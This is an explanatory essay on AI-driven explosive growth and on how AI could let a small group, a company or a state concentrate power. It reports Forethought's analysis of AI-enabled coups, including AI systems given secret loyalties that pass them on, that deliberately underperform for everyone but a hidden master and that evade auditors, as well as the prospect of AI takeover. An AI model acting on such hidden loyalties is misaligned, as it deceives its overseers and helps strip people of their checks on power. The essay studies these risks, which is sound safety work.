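# Explosive growth and AI-enabled concentration of power

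## Up to March 2025: why automated labour could speed up growth and widen a lead

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means that gross world product, the total output of all countries, grows by more than 30% a year. It now grows by about 3%. Some economists and AI researchers think growth could become explosive with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, with robots for the physical part. Growth that keeps speeding up could also turn a modest economic lead into an enormous one, and since 2025 several authors have asked whether a country, a company or a small group could use such a lead to gain power over everyone else.

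### When output can buy labour

Economists often write the output of an economy as

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output per year. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, and L is labour. A is the level of technology, which determines how much the economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent a is between 0 and 1 and sets how much capital matters relative to labour.

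If a = 0.3, doubling capital and labour together doubles output, since 2^0.3 × 2^0.7 = 2. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the same people now have twice as many machines to run. Raising output by another 23% requires doubling capital again. So in models of this kind, lasting growth has to come from more people or better technology, not just from adding machines.

Now suppose that output can also buy labour, because an AI system that does one worker's job can be built for a fixed sum. Investors split their money between AI workers and machines in whatever ratio pays best. At fixed prices that ratio stays constant, so L = m·K for some constant m. Substituting this into the equation gives Y = A·m^(1−a)·K, because the exponents on K add up to one. Output is now proportional to A·K, so adding capital no longer brings diminishing returns. If the economy invests a fixed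 share of its output, capital grows by a fixed percentage every year, and output grows with it.

That percentage could be large. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated it in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, holding technology constant. They estimated that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the computation a human brain performs and the price of computing hardware. Using US figures for capital and the workforce, they found that growth passes 30% a year once the economy saves about a fifth of its output, which is ordinary by Western standards. This result depends heavily on the $15,000 estimate, which assumes software as efficient as the brain. Even if the estimate is right, growth would be explosive but steady, and two countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes.

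For growth to accelerate, A has to rise as the economy gets bigger. The economy then has increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes the explanation for increasing returns from the economist Paul Romer. Two factories can use the same solar-panel design at once, but not the same machine. Doubling the factories and workers therefore doubles output even if the designs stay the same. But a doubled economy can also pay for twice as much research, which improves the designs, so output more than doubles. The result is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

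Ideas also get harder to find, which weakens this effect. Erdil and Besiroglu account for this using an estimate from US data that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling all inputs then multiplies output by roughly 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Returns would still be increasing if doubling capital and AI labour, with technology unchanged, raised output by only a little over 60% instead of 100%.

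### Davidson's history and Jones's doubts

Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same mechanism to explain past growth. World economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop: more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people came up with more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI workers would restore the loop, because the extra output from their ideas could buy more AI workers.

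Davidson grants that the ancient figures are unreliable, and that most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, which leaves no smooth curve to extrapolate. The neatest evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, their ranking in technology exactly matched the ranking of their initial populations. The match is striking, but there are only five data points, and Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

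Davidson's odds are therefore rough. The report's conclusion puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that such AI causes explosive growth. The figure in a summary of one of the report's appendices is about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu later put the odds at about even.

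The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, called 30% growth "very unlikely". Jones distrusts the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. If early growth was close to zero, even a small rise produces a huge ratio, and history securely shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Jones also points out that an economy growing at 30% a year becomes about 700 times larger in 25 years (Jones rounds this to 1,000), whereas American incomes today are about 100 times the starvation level. Davidson replied that a sceptic in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same words. And if everyone alive consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average output would be 100 times higher, which would take 18 years to reach at 30% growth. This answers the charge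 that such growth is inconceivable, but does little to show that it is likely.

Jones puts more weight on bottlenecks. When one good becomes cheap, spending moves to whatever remains slow and expensive. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but the effect on GDP was modest because corn had become cheap. Agriculture was once about half of the economy and is now a couple of per cent. Fully automating a task may not help either, because self-driving cars replace drivers but adding more cars does not make a trip across town faster.

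A small calculation shows how much this objection could limit growth. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of ten equally important tasks, a standard way to represent tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. If AI performs nine of them in unlimited quantity while the tenth stays as it was, output rises tenfold and then stops growing. So one unimproved task in ten rules out sustained explosive growth, but it still allows a burst, since a tenfold rise equals nearly nine years of growth at 30% a year.

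Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the objection into its current form in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They fitted a model of such weak links to seventy years of US data and ran it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If instead the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links have gone.

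The dispute is therefore partly about a definition. The growth argument assumes AI that does every task, which leaves no weak links among the things workers do. Jones also did not think machine learning was anywhere close to taking over general cognitive work, but that point now looks weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites AI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. This does not affect Jones's points about travel times and experiments that take years to run.

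### Two closed economies

What would accelerating growth do to a gap between countries? The simplest case makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size: the rate is k·Y, for some constant k. Output then follows a hyperbolic curve,

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is output at the start and t is time in years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this equation. Take two economies of size 60 and 40, with k = 0.0005 for both. They start out growing at 3% and 2%.

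| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

By year 33 the leader's share is nearly 100%, even though the follower has kept growing and is almost three times richer than at the start. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would still be 60%.

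This result depends mainly on three assumptions. The economies do not trade, so each one's growth depends only on its own size. Neither copies the other's technology. Growth has no physical limit, so the leader's output becomes infinite four months after the last row of the table, which does not happen in real economies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the usual point that frictions bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. Later work takes the objections about trade and copying most seriously.

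Making the growth rate proportional to output assumes a much stronger feedback than the evidence on research suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate points to a growth rate that rises roughly with output to the power 0.32. If the same two economies follow that curve, with the leader again starting at 3% growth, the leader's share is 69% by the time it has grown tenfold, compared with 86% in the table. To reach 98%, it would have to grow about 8,000-fold instead of 100-fold. The lead still widens, but physical limits could much more easily stop growth before the leader reaches that share.

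### A follower some years behind

A gap can also widen even if the larger economy gains no advantage from its size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI and robots to set off an "industrial explosion", in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. They estimate that a $100,000 robot, working about five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year, would do $250,000 worth of work a year for perhaps $25,000 in running costs. It would pay for itself in under six months. Only the first robots would earn this much, since the price of the work would fall as robots multiplied, but the estimate gives an idea of how strong the incentive to build them would be.

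If two countries follow the same path of accelerating growth, with one some time behind the other, the ratio between their sizes rises even though the delay stays constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example is an economy of size e^(t²), where e is about 2.718 and t counts units of time. The leader is one unit ahead, so its size is e^((t+1)²), and the ratio between the two is e^(2t+1). The leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. The follower always reaches the leader's current size one unit later, but in each unit the leader grows by a larger factor than in the one before. With ordinary exponential growth, a constant delay would mean a constant ratio.

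This version assumes less than the hyperbolic one. The curve e^(t²) keeps getting steeper without becoming infinite at any date, so the objection about infinite output does not apply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out this distinction in general: growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% do not show that a process is heading for infinity. The objection about copying still applies, because a follower who can copy shortens the delay. The lead is also temporary, because once the leader hits a limit and slows, the follower reaches the same limit one delay later.

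Whether a temporary lead is enough depends on what the leader can do with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A large share of world output does not by itself amount to such an advantage. The follower in year 30 of the table has 14% of the total and may well have nuclear weapons, and nothing in a growth equation shows that it would have to obey the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why a lead in output might still produce a decisive advantage. A leader with a far larger industrial base can build far larger arsenals. It could also use its head start to secure what latecomers will need, such as scarce minerals, sites for power generation and patents, so that its lead outlasts the growth that produced it.

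### What AI has added so far

Little of this is visible yet in the national accounts. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare actual output with what it would have been without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, building and equipping data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These are differences in the level of GDP, not additions to annual growth. They are small because roughly three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. They also cover only the added demand, and leave out whatever AI adds by doing work. Furman thinks productivity gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues likewise find a small effect on productivity so far, and date most of the recent pickup to before generative AI.

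Such numbers are weak evidence about AGI, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and the feedback loop requires AI that replaces labour nearly everywhere. They are more relevant to timing. In 2021, Davidson accepted that explosive growth should appear in some part of the economy before it appears in the whole, and took the lack of any such sign as a reason to doubt that it would come within two decades. The growth of companies making AI models may now be an early sign. Carollo and colleagues report that these companies have grown extremely fast and account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But many small industries have grown that fast without changing the growth rate of the whole economy.

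## April 2025: how a small group could use AI to seize power

A country's large lead in AI might benefit only a few of its people, if those few use the technology to take over the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

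The paper starts from the premise that rulers have always needed other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. All of them can refuse, so a ruler has to keep the support of enough of them. AI that could do all these jobs would remove this limit on a ruler's power.

Refusal matters because coups depend on what soldiers expect of one another. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a small force can succeed if everyone else believes it has already won. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a later article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. The same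 mechanism protects mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but almost none of them were in mature democracies.

Seizing power also doesn't guarantee keeping it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. A government that could use AI to do the work it otherwise needed people for might have been able to stay in power.

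### The size of the AI workforce

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work day and night all year, about five times a person's hours, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, and that a company could afford that much computation.

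Computing power in 2026 is far short of what a billion copies would need. A common estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a billion of them would need 700 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but a billion copies are still far more than any company's data centres could run. At the $15,000 per digital worker that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, they would also cost $15 trillion, about a seventh of a year's world output.

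The argument does not depend on billions, however, and Forethought also refers more loosely to "millions or billions". One million copies would equal five million workers, which is more than three times Amazon's workforce and plenty to replace the staff of an AI company or a ministry. It matters more whether the systems could do those jobs, including the physical ones. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but accepts that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

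### Three risk factors

An AI workforce has **singular loyalty** if it openly obeys one leader or small group above the law and the institution it works for. This could happen without a plot. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to check that orders are legal. If the same rule governed robots that had replaced the soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse illegal orders. A president could defend the arrangement by citing the role of commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that the spirit of the US Constitution clearly forbids it, but he was not confident that the text does, since the framers never considered a robot army.

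Writing a better rule is also hard. A machine that refuses illegal orders needs some way to decide who is right when the president, the legislature and the courts disagree about the law. A threat of war would leave less time to work this out.

The US military is already reorganising around autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and the Pentagon is preparing to set it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should start work late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). This supports the premise that armed forces will automate, but a new command does not show that machines will replace soldiers instead of assisting them, or whom the machines would obey if an order broke the law. Control may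 also stay fairly dispersed, since each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A **secret loyalty** is an AI system's hidden tendency to serve one person or group. The system would appear to work for its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought considers an AI company executive the most likely person to arrange this. In 2025 it would have been very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice, and because the deception that developers could train into a model was easy to discover. Both obstacles could become smaller once AI does the research. The executive would need no human accomplices, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. The AI that designed an army's new systems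 might already have been disloyal for years by the time the army tested them.

Detection methods would also improve, but auditors might have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model and its training data. Davidson does see one strong deterrent, the risk of being discovered later. Somebody could keep a copy of the model, and a test invented five years later could expose the plot. A head of state who openly demands loyalty does not run this risk.

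**Exclusive access** means only very few people can use the most capable AI. The number of leading projects could fall if costs rise, one project pulls ahead by automating its research, or a government merges them. Access could also narrow inside each project. Companies will probably withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and then from most of their staff. The researchers who now use the best models every day may also lose their jobs to AI. Executives and senior officials could be the only people left with full access.

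Insiders already have access to more powerful AI models than the public does. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources described unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

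None of this shows that access has narrowed to a handful of people within either company. The number of sources suggests that many insiders at least know about the models. They want to hold the models back because they fear what the models might do, not because they plan to exploit them. The two companies are also rivals, and both are in the same position.

Each risk factor also makes the others easier to bring about. Human engineers might refuse to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, but AI staff with singular loyalty to the chief executive would do it. Someone with exclusive access could get better political advice on getting openly loyal systems adopted, and could hide secret loyalties from auditors, whose tools would be weaker. A secretly loyal system could create exclusive access by working at full ability for its hidden master and deliberately doing worse for everyone else.

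### Routes to a coup, with and without fast growth

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI and a group of more conventional ones. They differ in what has to happen beforehand.

| Route | Needs autonomous forces already in service | Needs a large lead in AI | Needs rapid industrial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader openly controls military AI | Yes | No | No |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Yes | Probably, to escape detection | No |
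| Plotters hack military AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plotters secretly build their own force | No | Yes | Probably |
| AI assists a conventional coup or the gradual removal of checks on a leader | No | It would help | No |

Growth matters most for the secret build-up. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then physical work, earns trillions of dollars, and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company turns this industrial capacity into military force. The scenario requires something like the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

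A lead in AI research could also become a lead in weapons. Forethought expects one project's AI could contribute more intellectual work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But weapons also need prototypes, tests and factories. The bottlenecks Jones raised against explosive growth apply here too, so a tenfold lead in intellectual work might produce a much smaller lead in usable weapons.

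Automation is enough to weaken strikes, and explosive growth adds little to the effect. Strikes work because production stops when workers stay at home. In a fully automated economy, production would continue whether output was growing at 3% or 30% a year.

A leader who openly controls military AI could seize power without growth or unusually clever AI advisers. Davidson told AXRP that the strategy would be "quite obvious" to any head of state who had persuaded the country to accept robots loyal to the presidency. Elected leaders have already dismantled democracies without AI. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. This precedent makes the route less speculative than those that start inside a company, though it still requires robots that can replace soldiers and a political system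 that lets one person command them.

### Rivals, complicated armies and disobedient AI

AI that could help people plot a coup could also help others stop it. Davidson thinks even two independent AI companies would provide much of the protection, because each company's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties. One company's system could control a military robot while the other's could switch it off. This check on a company coup is available as long as OpenAI and Anthropic both have models near the frontier. It does much less against a head of state, because the government owns the robots and decides what software runs on them. Its opponents could have equally good AI but no way to install it.

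Davidson also doubts whether a company could secretly control an entire army. An automated military would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model to pilot every drone. Contractors and security staff would also review the designs. This variety and scrutiny might prevent hidden control. But Davidson suggests that a loyal tenth of the army could be enough for a coup if the other machines did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

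Plotters might not dare to rely on the AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI already has a secret agenda. An executive who was 95% sure of the AI would be giving up a comfortable life and taking a 5% chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy the AI throughout the economy has already accepted most of that risk. Filan answered that a plotter would have to push the AI into the armed forces faster than rivals did, and Davidson agreed that fear of misaligned AI could then hold the plotter back. Mills's sources describe the strongest internal models as difficult or impossible to control in tests, so this objection is stronger now than it was in 2025. But it deters only people who take the danger seriously, and a leader who wrongly trusted the AI could carry out the coup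 and later lose power to it.

Some people who worry more about AI takeover than about human coups ask whether preventing coups is desirable. Suppose that rule by a small group would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup that ruled out any later AI takeover would reduce the expected loss if the chance of takeover were otherwise above 10%.

The weakness of this calculation is that coups would replace good futures more often than bad ones. A coup leader has to arm the AI and do without most of the people who could supervise it. If the AI is untrustworthy, the attempt makes it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. If the AI hands power to the leader, it was probably trustworthy anyway, and without the coup probably nobody would have taken over. A coup in one country also wouldn't end the international race unless that country was far ahead.

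Many safeguards against human coups, such as audits for hidden goals and monitoring of large computations, would also make an AI takeover harder. Preventing coups and preventing AI takeover conflict mainly over whether to merge AI development into a single project. A merger could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would remove the rivals who might detect a plot.

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a coup would need perhaps two unlikely steps, each with a probability of about 40%, which gives 16% for both. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher still, since either a company or a president could attempt one. The estimate has no end date and is best read as a sign of how seriously Davidson takes the danger, not as a forecast.

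### Power without a coup

Power may become concentrated without anyone seizing the state. Hadshar argues that this could happen through a combination of power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and act together.

Governments have a practical reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Many oil states have had a similar problem, since a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its people. The effect is not inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

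Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government merges the country's AI projects under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the proposal fails after the council's AI systems, which run on Apex technology, forecast economic collapse. The public's AI advisers also argue for the merger. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force, but they have no reason to because it already decides in their favour.

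The US economy triples in this story. If that takes the six years from 2029, growth averages about 20% a year, which is very fast but below the threshold for explosive growth. The story depends instead on nearly everyone relying on AI advice from two companies, and on nobody being able to detect the bias. Competition could prevent this by giving people good advice from many sources. Hadshar also accepts that regulation might keep power dispersed, and that AI research may never speed itself up enough to give one company a lasting lead.

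Warnings about concentrated power could do harm. If leaders believe that their rivals are planning to seize power, they may try to seize it first. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make a coup by a chief executive harder but could make one by a president easier.

### Reach beyond one country

A coup in the country that leads in AI could affect other countries too. Davidson told AXRP that a democratic United States would probably not try to dominate the world, even with a large lead. Many influential Americans value trade and allies, and competition between American companies would keep AI prices down for foreigners. A dictator could overrule those Americans and order the companies to charge foreigners as much as possible or sell them nothing.

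Controlling one government would still not mean controlling the world, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output and other states have nuclear weapons.

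## August 2025 to 2026: could one country or company outgrow the world?

If growth speeds up, a country that leads in AI and starts with a quarter of world output could end up producing more than 99% of it without attacking anyone. Davidson examined this possibility in August 2025 in the Forethought essay that models growth with the hyperbolic curve. He works through four economic objections but leaves aside how other countries' armed forces might respond.

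### Trade and self-sufficiency

The earlier example of two closed economies left out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so if all the other countries traded among themselves and the US traded with no one, they would grow faster than the US. With world output at 100 and k = 0.0005, as in that example, the US share would fall from 25% to about 1% in 26 years.

A country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share that high. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of US output to output elsewhere is now one to three, and an eightfold increase in that ratio would give the US about 70% of the total. The same calculation would give China two thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took 400 years and still left 92%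 of output elsewhere. A bloc could pass half more easily, since the US, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

But no country can make everything it needs to grow. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and without them, an American chip industry would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. But if the other countries kept trading among themselves and lost only a third of their output, while the leader's still fell to a third, the leader's share would drop to 43%.

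A leader could avoid the shock by withdrawing from trade gradually, so that its growth slows but its output never falls. It could also use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that keep trade going and preserve its lead. A drop in output also matters less when growth is fast, because an economy that doubles every year recovers from a threefold drop in about 19 months.

### Copying the leader

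Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others, much harder to dismiss. Japan and China grew faster than the US for decades by adopting technology that already existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a lead in output as a lead in time, which helps show how much diffusion matters. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If that 14-year lead lasts until output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times larger. If copying shortens the lead to two years, the leader is only twice as large.

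Copying could be extremely hard to stop. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of performance against computation, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, and buyers can take chips and robots apart to learn how they work.

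Commercial incentives also favour diffusion. American AI companies would want to sell their services wherever there are workers and factories, and most of those are outside the US. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots there. Each deal would make both companies richer, but Germany would also gain know-how, and the US share of world output would shrink. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban deals that its own companies want.

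Copying might still be too slow for followers to keep up. A six-month delay in copying a product would matter little at today's growth rates, but it would leave followers 64-fold behind once output doubles every month. Followers with AI as good as the leader's could probably copy much faster, since copying a finished product should be easier than inventing one. So the objection that followers can copy the leader is strongest if the leader sells access to its best AI or if rivals soon match that AI.

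The fourth objection Davidson considers is that a winning bloc might itself split. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies mainly that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply does not apply to an alliance, which has no government above its members.

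Given these objections, Davidson thinks a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it has more than half of world output, will accept a short-term loss, and makes a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a country whose companies compete and whose citizens mostly don't want to impoverish other democracies, but a group that had seized power in a coup could force it through. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for the US and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, but is unsure whether even that would block enough copying.

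Resources in space could make such a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it had 90% of world output could keep that share. For space to create dominance rather than preserve it, a country with perhaps 60% of world output would have to be able to claim nearly all of these resources, and Davidson does not settle whether it could.

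### One company against the world

A company is easier to coordinate than a country because one management decides which trades to make, but it starts with far fewer resources. In Davidson's scenario, a company automates AI research, pulls ahead of its rivals and buys up most of the world's AI computing power, until it controls nearly all high-quality cognitive labour. It then has to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before a rival catches up.

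The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, or four times its yearly output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months of its monopoly left. If its factories and robots can double their own number every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

and has overtaken the rest of the world. But Davidson's own estimate is that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate the company has only $1 trillion × 2^0.75 = $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a per cent of the total. Even if it started with $10 trillion, its capital would have to double about every seven weeks.

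The calculation again favors the company by assuming that nobody else's capital grows in the meantime. The company would also need its government to let it build an industrial base that could equip an army.

Davidson later added in a note that the calculation should start from the AI that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress driven by AI improving AI software. Such AI would be much more capable than the first AGI, so it might design machines that multiply much faster, which would improve the company's prospects. Overall, the essay concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

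### A leader, a follower and four rates

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models how fast a follower would have to copy a leader to close the gap between them. The leader, which doesn't need to be the larger economy, gets a head start of between three months and two years, and the model tracks whether its lead then shrinks or grows.

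Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. The term refers to an advantage in resources, not the ability to coerce anyone, so saying that a country or company has one is a weaker claim than saying it has a decisive strategic advantage.

The simplest version assumes plentiful hardware and investment that responds quickly. After the head start, two equations describe it:

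change in x per year = λx·x + β·z

change in z per year = ρ·x + λz·z

Here x is the leader's lead in technology and z is its lead in deployment, meaning how much AI adds to its effective workforce. Both are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower, so zero means that the two are level. The four symbols are rates:

- λx is the rate at which a technology lead grows or fades by itself. It is negative if copying erodes the lead, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can.
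- λz is the equivalent rate for a deployment lead. Sytsma assumes that it is always negative.
- β measures how much a deployment lead adds to the technology lead, because the leader learns from using its AI.
- ρ measures how much a technology lead adds to the deployment lead, because better AI is worth using more widely.

Suppose λx and λz are both negative, so each lead would fade if it were on its own. A technology lead x can sustain a deployment lead of ρx/|λz|, since at that size the yearly gain ρx equals the yearly loss. That deployment lead in turn adds βρx/|λz| to the technology lead each year, while copying removes |λx|x. The technology lead therefore grows if

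βρ > λxλz

The right-hand side is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. So leads that would each fade alone can keep each other growing.

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The gap widens because βρ is 0.81, which is greater than λxλz at 0.04. In the "scaling wall" case, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The lead fades because βρ is only 0.005, while λxλz is 0.0625.

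While hardware lasts, the flywheel doubles the logarithm of the lead about once a year, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three. But this growth depends on extreme parameter values. With β at 0.9, a leader whose deployment gave it twice the follower's effective workforce per person would pull almost 90% further ahead in technology within a year, just by learning from use. Sytsma had no data for β or ρ and let both range from 0 to 1.

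In practice, the flywheel would soon run short of chips, data centres or electricity. This slows the leader but doesn't always stop the follower from falling further behind, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. If μ is the strength of that reinvestment and λh is the rate at which a hardware lead fades, the gap widens when βμ > λx(λh + μ). In the flywheel case, μ = 0.1 and λh = −0.2, so the left side is 0.09, the right side is 0.02, and the gap widens. The shortage then favours the leader, because the poorer follower can't afford enough new hardware to overcome it.

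### What 4,000 runs found

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. The lead faded in about 20% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster each year. In the rest, the gap was on course to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made 100-fold gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead faded.

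Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove the remaining two.

These shares depend on the range from which Sytsma drew λx, so they are not probabilities of real outcomes. The draws were spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight assume self-reinforcing progress, which always widens the gap in this model. About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without it.

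The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast (adding three times the current rate), that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. The calculation therefore assumes how much of a lead copying would erode, which is the question in dispute. It also produces an extra growth rate for the leader, whereas λx depends on the size of the existing lead. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times better.

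In the model, copying never gets proportionally stronger as the gap widens, even though a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, divergence would be less common, and gaps that would otherwise grow forever would become very large but stay finite.

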